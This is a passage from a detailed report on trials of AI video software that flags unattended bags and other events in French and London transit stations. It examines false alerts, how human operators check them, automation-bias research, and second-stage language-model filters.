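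The officers found the work discouraging, and the town concluded that the system had tied up staff who could have done more useful work. The town made substantial changes before trying again at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. It chose lower cameras with suitable resolution and raised the thresholds. Officers got several screens so they could do other work between alerts. The supplier set up an on-call service, and the national police assigned an officer who knew the town to supervise the settings.

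At the marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and the supplier could not correct it before the race was over. At the awards ceremony, poor coordination with the organisers left some detection areas in the wrong places. The technicians had more time at the Christmas market, and officers there said that the alerts made more sense, although many were still wrong. In all of Cannes's trials, officers went to the scene in response to only one alert. It was for a weapon at the funfair, which turned out to be a blunt katana won at a stall.

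The evidence for the improvement comes mostly from what officers and managers told a member of the Comité who visited in December. They had reason to want the second attempt to succeed, but they had also been frank about the first, so their account is believable. It does not show whether the higher thresholds also made the software miss more events.

Most of the people who used the software wanted to keep it. In an internal SNCF survey, five of six video operators favoured more trials, and one called the tool "always good to have". RATP's staff also strongly supported it, both in a questionnaire and when the Comité visited. SNCF's operators had all volunteered, so they were probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues would have been. But they checked the alerts themselves, so their opinion is good evidence that operators can tolerate around one false object alert per camera over several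 weeks. By comparison, the officers in Cannes received about 168 alerts per camera per day.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tried a similar system at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to *Smart Stations*, the review TfL's technology department wrote afterwards, the system used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. It sent alerts to the station's supervisors on a desktop computer or a tablet. TfL had deliberately chosen a busy station with few staff, whereas the French had tested their system where there were unusually many staff.

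TfL also looked for many more kinds of event. It started with 77 ideas and settled on 11 groups, from people on the track to passengers in wheelchairs, who might not know that the station had no lift. Before TfL switched on each type of alert, staff acted out the event to train the software. For example, a police firearms officer walked through the closed station with a handgun and a machete.

The system produced more than 44,000 alerts in the year. About 25,000 were only for statistics, mainly on fare evasion, and just over 19,000 went to supervisors, who received an average of 55 a day. Only 76 alerts, including tests, were for unattended items, or about one every five days. TfL calls the results promising and reports that staff investigated further when necessary. However, it does not separate real unattended items from false alerts and tests, so readers cannot calculate the precision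 or the detection rate from the 76 alerts.

Supervisors had to classify each alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. The first two categories separate relevant alerts from those that are correct but not relevant. Staff marked only 1 percent as invalid, but this figure is hard to compare with SNCF's 62 percent of false alerts for unattended objects because it covers all kinds of event and depends on supervisors taking the time to classify alerts. Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters alone caused 644 alerts, over 3 percent of those sent to staff. TfL turned off both triggers because the software confused e-scooters with children's scooters and produced large numbers of false alerts. Supervisors had evidently not marked all of these as invalid.

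Correct alerts were a nuisance too. The software detected litter very accurately, including newspapers and paper cups that passengers had left behind, but the supervisors did not want to know about every cup. The litter alert irritated the staff so much that TfL turned it off. Another alert reported people who passed the gates at the ends of the platforms. It kept detecting train drivers, who walked through whenever a train ended its journey there, so TfL stopped monitoring one of the gates.

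TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary. Twenty-five supervisors and managers used it, some on every shift. Others worked at the station only occasionally and forgot their passwords, and a few did not want to use it. Staff acknowledged over 60 percent of the alerts sent to them, but only 36 percent of those about passenger safety on the platforms, such as people leaning over the edge or staying beyond the yellow line. Use declined in the later months.

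Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL therefore set the system to automatically acknowledge any alert left for an hour. This lowers the average without anyone responding faster, and an alert about a bag can look settled when nobody has opened the alert. A control room measuring how well people check alerts should count automatic acknowledgements separately.

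The alerts also had benefits. Supervisors responded to more than 300 of them by making an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line, and to others by sending staff to people who had entered closed areas or gone onto the track. TfL did not compare Willesden Green with a similar station without the software, so it is unclear how many of these people staff would have noticed anyway.

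TfL's team watched hours of recordings, noted cases of fare evasion that the software had missed and used them to train it further, which the French rules did not allow. The number of alerts then rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier version had missed many cases.

TfL continued with narrower trials. In January 2025, Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* described one at Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway, where software looked for people and objects on the rails and alerted the control centre. TfL was then looking for more sites for similar trials later that year. The French software also handled people on the track relatively well, and an alert about them is much more likely to matter than one about a paper cup.

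### The dispute over the results

The Comité judged the operational benefit of the French trials limited but real. It found that the software had sometimes drawn operators' attention to suspicious situations they would otherwise have missed, but that very few interventions resulted. It declined to recommend either keeping or abandoning the system, a choice it considered political. It also warned that a trial limited to special events and two products could not show whether screening software is worthwhile in general.

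The users were more positive. The Paris police prefect told the National Assembly that he strongly favoured an extension. RATP had 263 percent more unattended objects on its network in 2023 than in 2019, and says that early detection could soon become essential. It concedes that suppliers would first have to train the software on its own stations. SNCF argues that there were only seven interventions because so many security staff were on duty, and that an ordinary period would produce many more.

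This explanation is reasonable, but the trials could not test it. If the software finds nothing that staff have missed, the reason may be that there were unusually many staff, or that the software is not much use. A trial over several ordinary months, with the software switched on at some stations and off at similar ones, could show which.

The law committee of the French Senate came to a related conclusion. In its summary report, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), the committee supported an extension and proposed longer trials outside major events, in clearly defined places with serious security risks. It also wanted users to have more choice of supplier and assessors to have more independence. The committee objected to judging the software by interventions alone, because an alert can also help an operator who checks it and rightly decides to do nothing. That is true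 when the operator rules out a real danger, but an alert about a bucket only gives the operator unnecessary work. Counting relevant alerts separately distinguishes these cases.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, objected to the trials in principle. It met members of the Comité in June 2024, before the Games, so its criticism did not rest on the results. It called the Olympics a pretext for making an intrusive technology legal and described the software's effectiveness as derisory. It also feared a ratchet effect, in which each accepted use would lead to a more intrusive one and eventually to facial recognition. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, made similar points in January 2025. It added that operators might follow the software's prompts instead of looking for trouble themselves, and that authorities might use the software to justify putting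 fewer people on the ground.

The small number of interventions supports the criticism that the software is ineffective, at least for events with many police. The ratchet argument is harder to assess because it concerns the future, but the users' wishes lend it some support. One RATP employee wanted the software to find unlicensed street sellers. SNCF's operators suggested an automatic search for people in real time, and the police in Cannes wanted to track number plates. In London, TfL first blurred every face, but when it extended the trial, it removed the blurring for suspected fare evaders so that it could identify repeat offenders.

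The French trials used the software only for the eight permitted events, and the Comité found no breach of fundamental rights in its design or use. The Sénat wants any extension to keep the ban on facial recognition and the limit to listed events. These safeguards make gradual expansion harder, although a later parliament could remove them.

Part of the dispute is about a different project, Prevent PCP, a European programme in which SNCF and RATP took part. La Quadrature du Net (2024) filed a complaint against it with CNIL in May 2024. SNCF's documents described real-time alerts for abandoned luggage and a test of how reliably algorithms could follow the owners. In a December note, La Quadrature du Net (2024) explained that such software builds a profile of a person from clothing, build, height, skin colour and accessories, and can then pick that person out from everyone else on camera. The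 association considers this illegal and wrote that the project was running in Paris and Marseille. According to the Comité, the two companies cancelled the operational tests planned for 2024 because the new law did not allow this kind of search.

Prevent PCP addresses a weakness of the software in the Olympic trials, which could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger standing next to the bag. Following people by their appearance might reduce false alerts and missed events, and help staff return a suitcase before they have to close a platform. It would also let the operator track anybody in the station. The Comité lists this question among those that parliament would have to decide, but does not answer it.

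Opinion polls show public support for using the software. In one from September 2024, 63 percent of respondents wanted the trials to become general practice. But students from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, interviewed 40 SNCF passengers and found that they struggled to understand how the software worked and how it differed from facial recognition. The posters in stations were often too small to notice, and only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the trial during the Olympics. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that passengers agreed to the trial.

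The debate has since turned to the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In an opinion on the bill for those Games, the Assemblée nationale discusses how the trial of the software should work there. The government office for the 2024 Games had already argued that the software would suit large, unfenced mountain areas, since it had been most useful on the open ground at Vaires-sur-Marne. That is a good argument for using it to detect intruders, but it has little relevance to unattended bags, which the software will still have to find among crowds and furniture in the stations on the way.

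## Why human checkers follow the machine or stop attending to it

In France and London, staff had to separate real events from false alerts. Operators can make opposite mistakes when they do this. One may trust the software and accept an alert about a suitcase whose owner is sitting beside it. Another, after a week of false alerts about benches and buckets, may dismiss an alert about a bag that really has been abandoned. Operators can also handle every alert correctly but stop watching everything else, and so miss a bag that the software didn't flag, even though it is visible on the video wall.

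Research on these errors usually starts from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey. They distinguish automation bias from complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little because it normally works, and explain both by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one, as they can for an operator with a radio, a telephone and an alert queue. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

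### Accepting a wrong alert

Checking alerts is similar to the job of a border officer who uses face-recognition software to help compare a traveller with a passport photograph. Researchers can measure how accurately people compare faces because they know the right answer for every pair. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, asked people to judge pairs of faces that were already labelled on screen, with labels such as "same" or "different". Most labels were right, but people made more errors on pairs with a wrong label in all three experiments.

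In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured how often people gave up a correct answer. They showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time (72 of the 78 pairs).

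Participants got 65.3 percent right alone and 78.9 percent with the system's help. Anyone who had copied the system's answers would have scored 13 percentage points higher than the average participant, so people were rejecting a lot of good advice. They also accepted bad advice on the six pairs that the system got wrong, where accuracy fell by about 45 percent of its original level when people had seen the faces for 2 or 5 seconds, and by 31 percent when they had seen them for 10.

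People were poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer on 16 percent of the pairs it got right and 18 percent of those it got wrong. Their own confidence mattered far more. People who had been guessing switched on about a third of pairs, and people who had been sure switched on about 7 percent, whether or not the system was right. This suggests that operators in a station are most likely to follow the software when the picture is dark, distant or crowded, which is also when the software makes many of its mistakes.

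The experiment was harder than control room work in one respect, because participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, while an operator can rewind the video. Hua and colleagues found no significant effect of time pressure on how often people accepted the system's errors, but they included only two errors for each viewing time, so they could not rule out an increase. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces produced no significant results.

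There is less evidence from surveillance video. Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, had 30 people watch 20 minutes of crowd video and point out abnormal behaviour, first without help and then, two weeks later, with software that detected it. With the software, people without training were faster and found more, but also made more mistakes. Trained people were faster and missed less without making more mistakes, which is more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. Because everyone used the software in the second session, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes.

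Wrongly accepting an alert is usually easier to correct than wrongly dismissing one, because a guard goes to look only if the operator accepts the alert. A guard sent to an "abandoned" suitcase, for example, will probably find the owner next to it.

### Ignoring a correct alert

People who experience many false alarms begin to ignore alarms in general, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They measure it by compliance, the degree to which people act on an alarm. Huegli (2021) explains in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* that compliance depends on the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Because bombs are so rare, an aid can be highly accurate over all the bags it scans even though a large share of the alarms its users see are false.

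The best test comes from airports, where software marks areas of an X-ray image that may contain explosives and a screener decides whether to have the bag searched. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a simulation of this job in which 122 working screeners used aids of differing reliability. One aid raised false alarms on 20 percent of harmless bags, and only 30 percent of its alarms were correct. Screeners who used it ignored about half of its correct alarms when the explosive was hard to see. When fewer than half of an aid's alarms are correct, the researchers recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to them.

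During the Olympics, the French systems' precision for unattended objects was around that level or lower, at 38 percent for SNCF and 22 percent for RATP. But airport screeners judge an image every few seconds, while SNCF's operators got only about one false object alert per camera in the whole Games, so these figures don't mean that French operators ignored half the real bags. Cannes, with an alert every 30 seconds, is much closer to the conditions that produce a cry-wolf effect.

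People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people who seldom encountered a target learned to give up quickly, often before they would have had time to find one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* (2022) attributes the effect at airports to a shift in how readily screeners respond. The effect also occurs when people look for pairs of faces that show two different people, as when a traveller uses somebody else's passport, according to a study by Papesh and Goldinger cited in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

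| What people checked | Share that were real cases | Share of real cases they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated luggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 50% | 7% |
| Simulated luggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 10% | 16% |
| Simulated luggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 1% | 30% |
| Pairs of faces (Papesh and Goldinger) | 50% | 25% |
| Pairs of faces (Papesh and Goldinger) | 10% | Nearly 50% |
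| SNCF's object alerts, counting relevant ones as real | 8% | Unknown |
| RATP's object alerts, counting relevant ones as real | 1% | Unknown |

For someone who checks alerts, the prevalence of real events equals the software's precision. First-pass screening therefore helps with this problem even when most alerts are false, because real events are more common among the alerts than in the raw video. In the invented control room, one minute of video in 43,200 contained an event, while 19 percent of the alerts at setting B were real. But if operators look for events that matter, prevalence is the share of alerts that are relevant, and at RATP that share was as low as the prevalence in the hardest of Wolfe's conditions.

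Becoming harder to convince can be rational. By the rule that gives the best threshold for software, somebody who considers a wrong dismissal and a needless escalation equally bad should demand much stronger evidence when relevant alerts are rare. At SNCF's rate, the evidence should be about 12 times as common among relevant alerts as among the others, and at RATP's about 95 times. If a wrong dismissal is 100 times as bad as a needless escalation, RATP's figure falls to about 1. Operators may find the two errors hard to weigh because they regularly see needless escalations anger passengers and stop trains, but may go through a whole career without seeing the harm a wrong dismissal can do.

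### Not looking where there is no alert

Marking part of an image draws attention away from the rest. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* with 112 professional airport screeners, 99 of whom they included in the analysis. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The software put a red frame around 48 of the bombs and also raised 32 wrong alarms.

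The groups differed in which bags got the wrong alarms. For one group, all 32 were on bags without any prohibited item. For another, all 32 were miscues, where the frame marked something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the same bag. A third group got half of each. Screeners missed more knives when the software gave miscues. Knives are harder to see than guns and take longer to find, and the frame apparently cut the search short.

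Huegli and colleagues had already warned the screeners that an alarm might be a miscue and had given them 66 practice images with feedback, so a reminder seems a weak remedy. CASRA (2025), the Swiss research centre that supplied the images, nevertheless recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Huegli and colleagues also suggest sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second inspection, so that nobody has to decide from the marked image.

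In a station, the equivalent would be a box around a cleaner's bucket while a rucksack stands under a bench in the same picture. SNCF had refused such boxes because it wanted its operators to analyse the whole scene, and this experiment supports its caution. The dispute with RATP remains unsettled, because an operator without a box may fail to find the cause of the alert. An operator who has identified the bucket should look over the rest of the picture before closing the alert.

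Operators can also neglect whole cameras. One proposed solution is software that tracks their eyes. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, describe Scantracker, a headset display that flashes yellow brackets around neglected cameras, warns operators who stare at one camera too long, and suggests a short rest when their eye movements slow down. In an earlier simulation by Tremblay and colleagues with eight camera feeds, the tool changed how people searched the screens but did not help them detect more incidents.

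Marois and colleagues then took Scantracker to the control centre of Quebec City airport, which has a wall of 60 camera feeds. Ten operators took part, four with the tool and six without. The study collected their opinions and measured their workload, but it could not test detection because security rules prevented the researchers from staging incidents. It showed that operators could use the tool during a shift. The only evidence on detection still comes from the simulation, which found no gain.

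When operators stop watching cameras that raise no alerts, the station misses whatever they would have noticed there. With 1,400 cameras each, operators would not have watched most of them anyway. The loss is in the places that experienced staff used to check on a hunch, and neither the French trials nor the Willesden Green trial measured it.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Some features of these experiments make people look worse than they would at work. Face-matching participants were mostly members of the public with nothing at stake, and they could not ask a colleague or send somebody to look. Other features make people look better. In the 2025 screening experiment, 24 percent of the bags contained a prohibited item, and the screeners worked in a quiet room for about 90 minutes. Control-room operators are interrupted, and an operator in a local police station may see one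 critical incident every four days, according to a figure cited by Marois and colleagues. Boredom with an alert that is always wrong can also build up over months, which a session of an hour or two cannot reproduce.

Working operators do not always follow laboratory patterns. In a study by Donald and colleagues, specialists improved during a 90-minute watch, although theory predicted a decline. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to other settings than their size. Screeners and members of the public both followed wrong advice or a misplaced mark, and both low precision and low prevalence make correct alarms easier to dismiss. Sizes are less likely to carry over because a figure such as "half of the correct alarms ignored" comes from one aid, used with one set of targets at one airport.

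The published results from France and London do not include the share of real events that CCTV operators wrongly dismiss after the software has flagged them. Without that figure, a control room cannot tell whether a low number of interventions reflects a quiet station or careless checking.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Together, the experiments gave 370 comparisons.

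On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This last difference was small but statistically significant, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference in average performance divided by how much performance varies. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers as saying that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

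When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73 percent right, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whether to trust their own answer or the machine's.

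Hua's face-matching experiment fits the losing pattern, since the system was 92 percent accurate and people 65 percent. Checking alerts about unattended bags is closer to the bird example. The French software mistook benches, puddles and seated people for luggage, but an operator who finds the object can recognise these at a glance. A human check should therefore add something here, as long as the operator has time to look.

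This advantage may not last. If a supplier stops the software from raising false alerts about benches and puddles, the remaining alerts will be the difficult ones, such as a bag with several strangers around it, and people may be no better at those than the software. The meta-analysis also mostly covers decisions that people made one after another with the AI's output in front of them. It does not test the larger benefit of first-pass screening, which is that software can process video that nobody would have watched.

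### Ben Green's argument and the reply

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human check instead of showing that the system works. In Green's view, this gives false reassurance and allows "vendors and agencies to shirk accountability for algorithmic harms", while blame falls on the operator, who had little chance of catching the error.

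A weak human check may do no harm if everybody knows it is weak, but Green argues that people tend not to know. A ministry that would hesitate to buy software with 38 percent precision may buy it if an operator looks at every alert. The ministry may then feel less need to find out how many events the software misses, even though the operator cannot correct those misses.

One objection is that operators do filter out many false alerts. During the Olympics, operators in RATP's screening room stopped all 516 false alerts and passed on 14 correct ones. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the alert about the bag of crisps in two minutes, and the failure came afterwards. Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that predict something nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a video operator can check an alert by zooming in on a bench,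 for example.

This reply is right about false alerts, but it doesn't show that operators use judgement, because an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would also stop every false one. A control room also needs to know that operators let real alerts through, and RATP's 14 cases are too few to establish that. Time also matters. Green said that the people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The officers in Cannes had the same problem, with less than a minute for each alert.

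Green would still allow human oversight, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. France met part of this standard because parliament authorised a limited trial and demanded an assessment, but the assessment focused on the software's alerts rather than on how accurately people checked them.

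### Judging first and showing confidence

If a machine's answer biases people, they could give their own answer before seeing it. This has the most support when nobody changes their answer afterwards and a fixed rule combines the two. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes that cancelled out.

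Letting people revise their answer after they see the system's loses much of the benefit of judging first. All of Hua's participants answered before they saw the system's answer, and many still abandoned correct answers. The experiment had no group that saw the system's answer from the start, so judging first may have reduced the bias somewhat, but it clearly did not prevent it.

An operator who opens an alert knows that the software has flagged something, even if the screen hides what. An independent judgement would require mixing unflagged clips into the queue. In the invented control room at setting B, adding one unflagged clip for every alert would raise the checking time from 56 minutes a day to almost two hours. That is a lot of time to spend every day, but it would be manageable one day a month and would show whether operators can tell alerts from ordinary video at all.

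Another remedy is to show how confident the software is. Mueller and colleagues had people judge 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed two different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with help from a face-recognition system that made no mistakes on this set. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but even with help, nobody judged every pair correctly.

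People who saw only the answer, without the score, became more biased toward saying "match". That was nearly always correct, but it led them to miss more of the rare mismatches. People who saw the score hesitated to say "match" when it was close to the threshold. The comparison is slightly weak because the groups took part in consecutive experiments and were not randomly assigned from one sample.

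The bias also affected the answers people gave before they saw the system's label for a pair, because the "match" labels on earlier pairs had already changed how they judged the next one. This is another reason why judging first is not enough. In a control room the usual answer is "false alert", so the same drift would lead operators to dismiss too many alerts. Showing a score next to each alert might slow this drift.

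Confidence information can also make the work easier. *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013) simulated a system that reported its confidence while people detected and tracked targets. When this information was reliable, people had a lower workload and more attention to spare. *Hotspot* (2016) tested a display that combines unreliable detections from several videos. People did better with this display than with basic software support or none.

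In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A confidence score is still worth showing because it is easy to add and seems to reduce bias and effort, but it probably won't make control room operators much more accurate.

### Rotation and feedback

Airport screeners change position often, and European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. These measures address fatigue, which is at most part of the problem here. In Mueller's experiment, the bias was already strong in the first quarter of the pairs, which took people only five or six minutes. Moving operators between alerts and other work may still help by keeping them practised at searching video for themselves.

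Operators seldom learn that they have wrongly dismissed an alert, because nobody investigates it further, so nothing corrects a habit of dismissing too quickly. A supervisor could provide feedback by rechecking a random tenth of the dismissed alerts with more time and more cameras. At RATP's volume, that would be about ten alerts a day. But so few of them would be real events that most operators would go months without hearing of a mistake.

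### Inserted test items

Airports make these rare targets more common through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who suspect a prohibited item press a button, and the system immediately tells them whether it was a test. If it was, they look at the bag again without the inserted item. The system also records how many inserted items screeners catch.

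In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked whether the resulting scores are meaningful. They analysed 1.2 million test items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The items appeared in 2.9 percent of bags. Reliability, measured from 0 to 1, is high when scores reflect lasting differences between screeners more than the luck of getting easy or hard items. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

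Lengthening the test by a factor of k raises a reliability of r to

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 items and 0.9 requires about 390. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for somebody's job.

They also compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on inserted items were more likely to catch the real ones. An earlier, much smaller study had found this link in one set of data but not in another, so the larger study is valuable support for using inserted items to measure screeners' performance. It did not compare airports with and without inserted items, so it does not show how much using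 them improves detection.

A control room could do the same with recordings of staged bags, which would appear in the queue as ordinary alerts. RATP's room handled about 100 alerts a day, of which 0.7 percent were worth passing on. Adding four test alerts a day would raise the share that deserve a response to about 4 percent and take six minutes, at 90 seconds each. After 25 days there would be 100 results, which would give the room the kind of evidence that Green demands. If operators had wrongly dismissed ten of the test alerts, the true rate of wrong dismissals would probably be between 5 and 18 percent.

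Scoring individuals would take much longer. If eight operators shared the four daily tests, each would need 200 days to complete 100 tests and more than two years to complete 390. A manager should therefore use the results to judge the room's procedures and staffing before using them to judge a person.

Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of the inserted test images looked unrealistic. Operators who can recognise a test will pass it without having learned to check real alerts. A score that counts only detected test items also rewards people for escalating everything, so needless escalations should be counted too. The screen must reveal the test as soon as the operator decides, before anyone sends a guard or closes a platform in response.

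## When software also dismisses alerts or starts the response

People tend to dismiss real alerts when most alerts are false, so suppliers have begun to sell a second layer of software that checks alerts before an operator sees them. It usually relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. When the first detector flags a bag left unattended for a minute, the model describes the scene in the clip and assesses whether the alert is correct. The system can close the alert or move it up or down the operator's list. Some suppliers also offer agents, in which a model chooses its own next steps, such as opening another camera or playing a warning.

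### One alert, step by step

The American chip maker NVIDIA documents a system of this kind in enough detail to follow an alert through it. NVIDIA's *Alerts Microservice* and NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* use examples such as vehicle collisions and missing hard hats, and NVIDIA also has a public-safety version that detects tailgating, where somebody follows another person through a controlled door. Set up for unattended bags, the system would work like this:

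1. Staff write an instruction for this type of alert. In the collision example, the model must choose between "(A) Collision" and "(B) No collision", so here it would choose between an unattended bag and no unattended bag.
2. A detector finds objects in the live video, and fixed rules turn its results into an alert with a camera number, a start time and an end time. The alert joins a queue.
3. The service uses the camera number and times to fetch the matching piece of the recording.
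4. The model receives the clip and the instruction, and returns its reasoning and an answer.
5. The service translates the answer into "confirmed", "rejected" or "unverified" and stores it with the original alert. For confirmed alerts, it can ask the model for a longer description of what happened.
6. The operator's screen retrieves the alerts. The operator can choose to see only the verified ones.

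The model processes only the clip it receives. If the clip starts after the owner has left, it does not show who brought the bag, but an operator could rewind further. In the collision example, the model gets ten frames, which would be one every six seconds for a one-minute clip. NVIDIA warns that clips of only a couple of seconds can make the model less accurate.

The system can also fail for reasons other than the model's judgment of an alert. The detector may produce alerts faster than the model can check them, which creates a backlog like the one operators face on a busy day. One known fault is that the software sometimes stores a valid "rejected" answer as a failed verification. If the detector crashes and restarts, it does not reconnect to the cameras by itself and raises no more alerts, which would look to an operator like a quiet shift.

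### Two filters in series

A bag reaches the operator only if both the detector and the second filter let it through. If the detector catches 90 percent of real events and the second filter keeps 95 percent of the real alerts it receives, the combined detection rate is

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

The second filter can therefore never raise the detection rate. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which tests the same arrangement on software that scans websites for security holes, states that the whole chain cannot find more than its first stage found.

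The second filter can improve precision. In the invented control room, setting A detects 9 of 10 real events a day and raises 150 false alerts. The table shows the effect of adding a second filter that keeps 95 percent of the real alerts, for different numbers of false alerts removed.

| Share of false alerts removed | Real alerts left per day | False alerts left per day | Precision | Checking time per day |
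|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.55 | 15 | 36% | 35 minutes |
| 50% | 8.55 | 75 | 10% | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| None | 8.55 | 150 | 5.4% | Almost 4 hours |

With the first row's figures, the second filter is much better than raising the threshold to setting B, which found 7 events and took 56 minutes. With the last row's figures, the filter lowers precision to slightly below the 5.7 percent the control room had without it.

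The applicable row depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes. Suppose the second filter correctly rejects 90 percent of ordinary harmless scenes. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it also rejects 90 percent of the detector's false alerts. But those alerts come from the harmless scenes that look most like an unattended bag, and a puddle shaped like a suitcase may fool both filters. A supplier's figure for ordinary video is therefore a poor guide to how many false alerts the filter will remove.

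Two studies added a second check to software that detects people in drone video, with different results. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), the check analysed how each detected object moved over time. On video without people, it cut false detections from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame at a low threshold and from 0.012 to 0.004 at a higher one. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a computer on the ground re-examined a small image cropped around each detection. This made no measurable difference to the number of false detections when the first detector was strong. A likely reason is that movement gave the check new information, while the cropped images contained only what the detector had already seen.

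New information can come from sources other than a language model. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector that gave false alarms for clouds, steam and grey surfaces. The researchers made it wait until it had detected fire in several frames, and added checks on the size and colour of the supposed fire. They report far fewer false alarms and almost no loss of real ones. For bags, the useful new information would be footage from before the alert or from a second camera with a view behind the pillar.

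A filter that suits other events can also discard every unattended bag. *Cerberus* first drops frames in which nothing moves. This kept over 99 percent of the unusual events in its test videos because nearly all of them involved motion, but it would drop frames of a suitcase standing alone in an empty corridor. Bosch's alarm-checking service ignores stationary objects, and a safety system for mines drops all frames without a person in them. These filters make sense for detecting intruders and careless miners, but placed after a bag detector, they would remove almost all of its correct alerts.

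### How many real events the second filter loses

Most recent video studies give a model raw clips, whereas a second filter receives only what a detector has flagged. The closest test of closing alerts comes from computer security. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts about possible attacks and closed about 90 percent of the false ones, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 real attack cases that the earlier stage had detected. The share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53 percent to between 30 and 37 percent.

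If a second filter lost real bag alerts at that rate, the invented control room would find 5 or 6 events a day instead of 9. That is fewer than at setting B, which needs no model. To do as well as B, the second filter would have to keep at least 7 of the 9 real alerts, or 78 percent. A control room that measures only how many alerts the software closes would not notice that real ones were being lost.

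Models given raw video from fixed cameras have also missed many abnormal events. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, cut test videos into clips of one to three seconds and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each showed anything abnormal. With a general instruction, the model found between 1 and 18 percent of the abnormal clips. When the instruction named the kinds of event to look for, the best result rose to 53 percent, and 81 percent of the clips flagged in that test were abnormal. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the term "normality bias" for this tendency, in which models often fail to recognise crime and describe it as something milder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, so larger and newer ones may do better.

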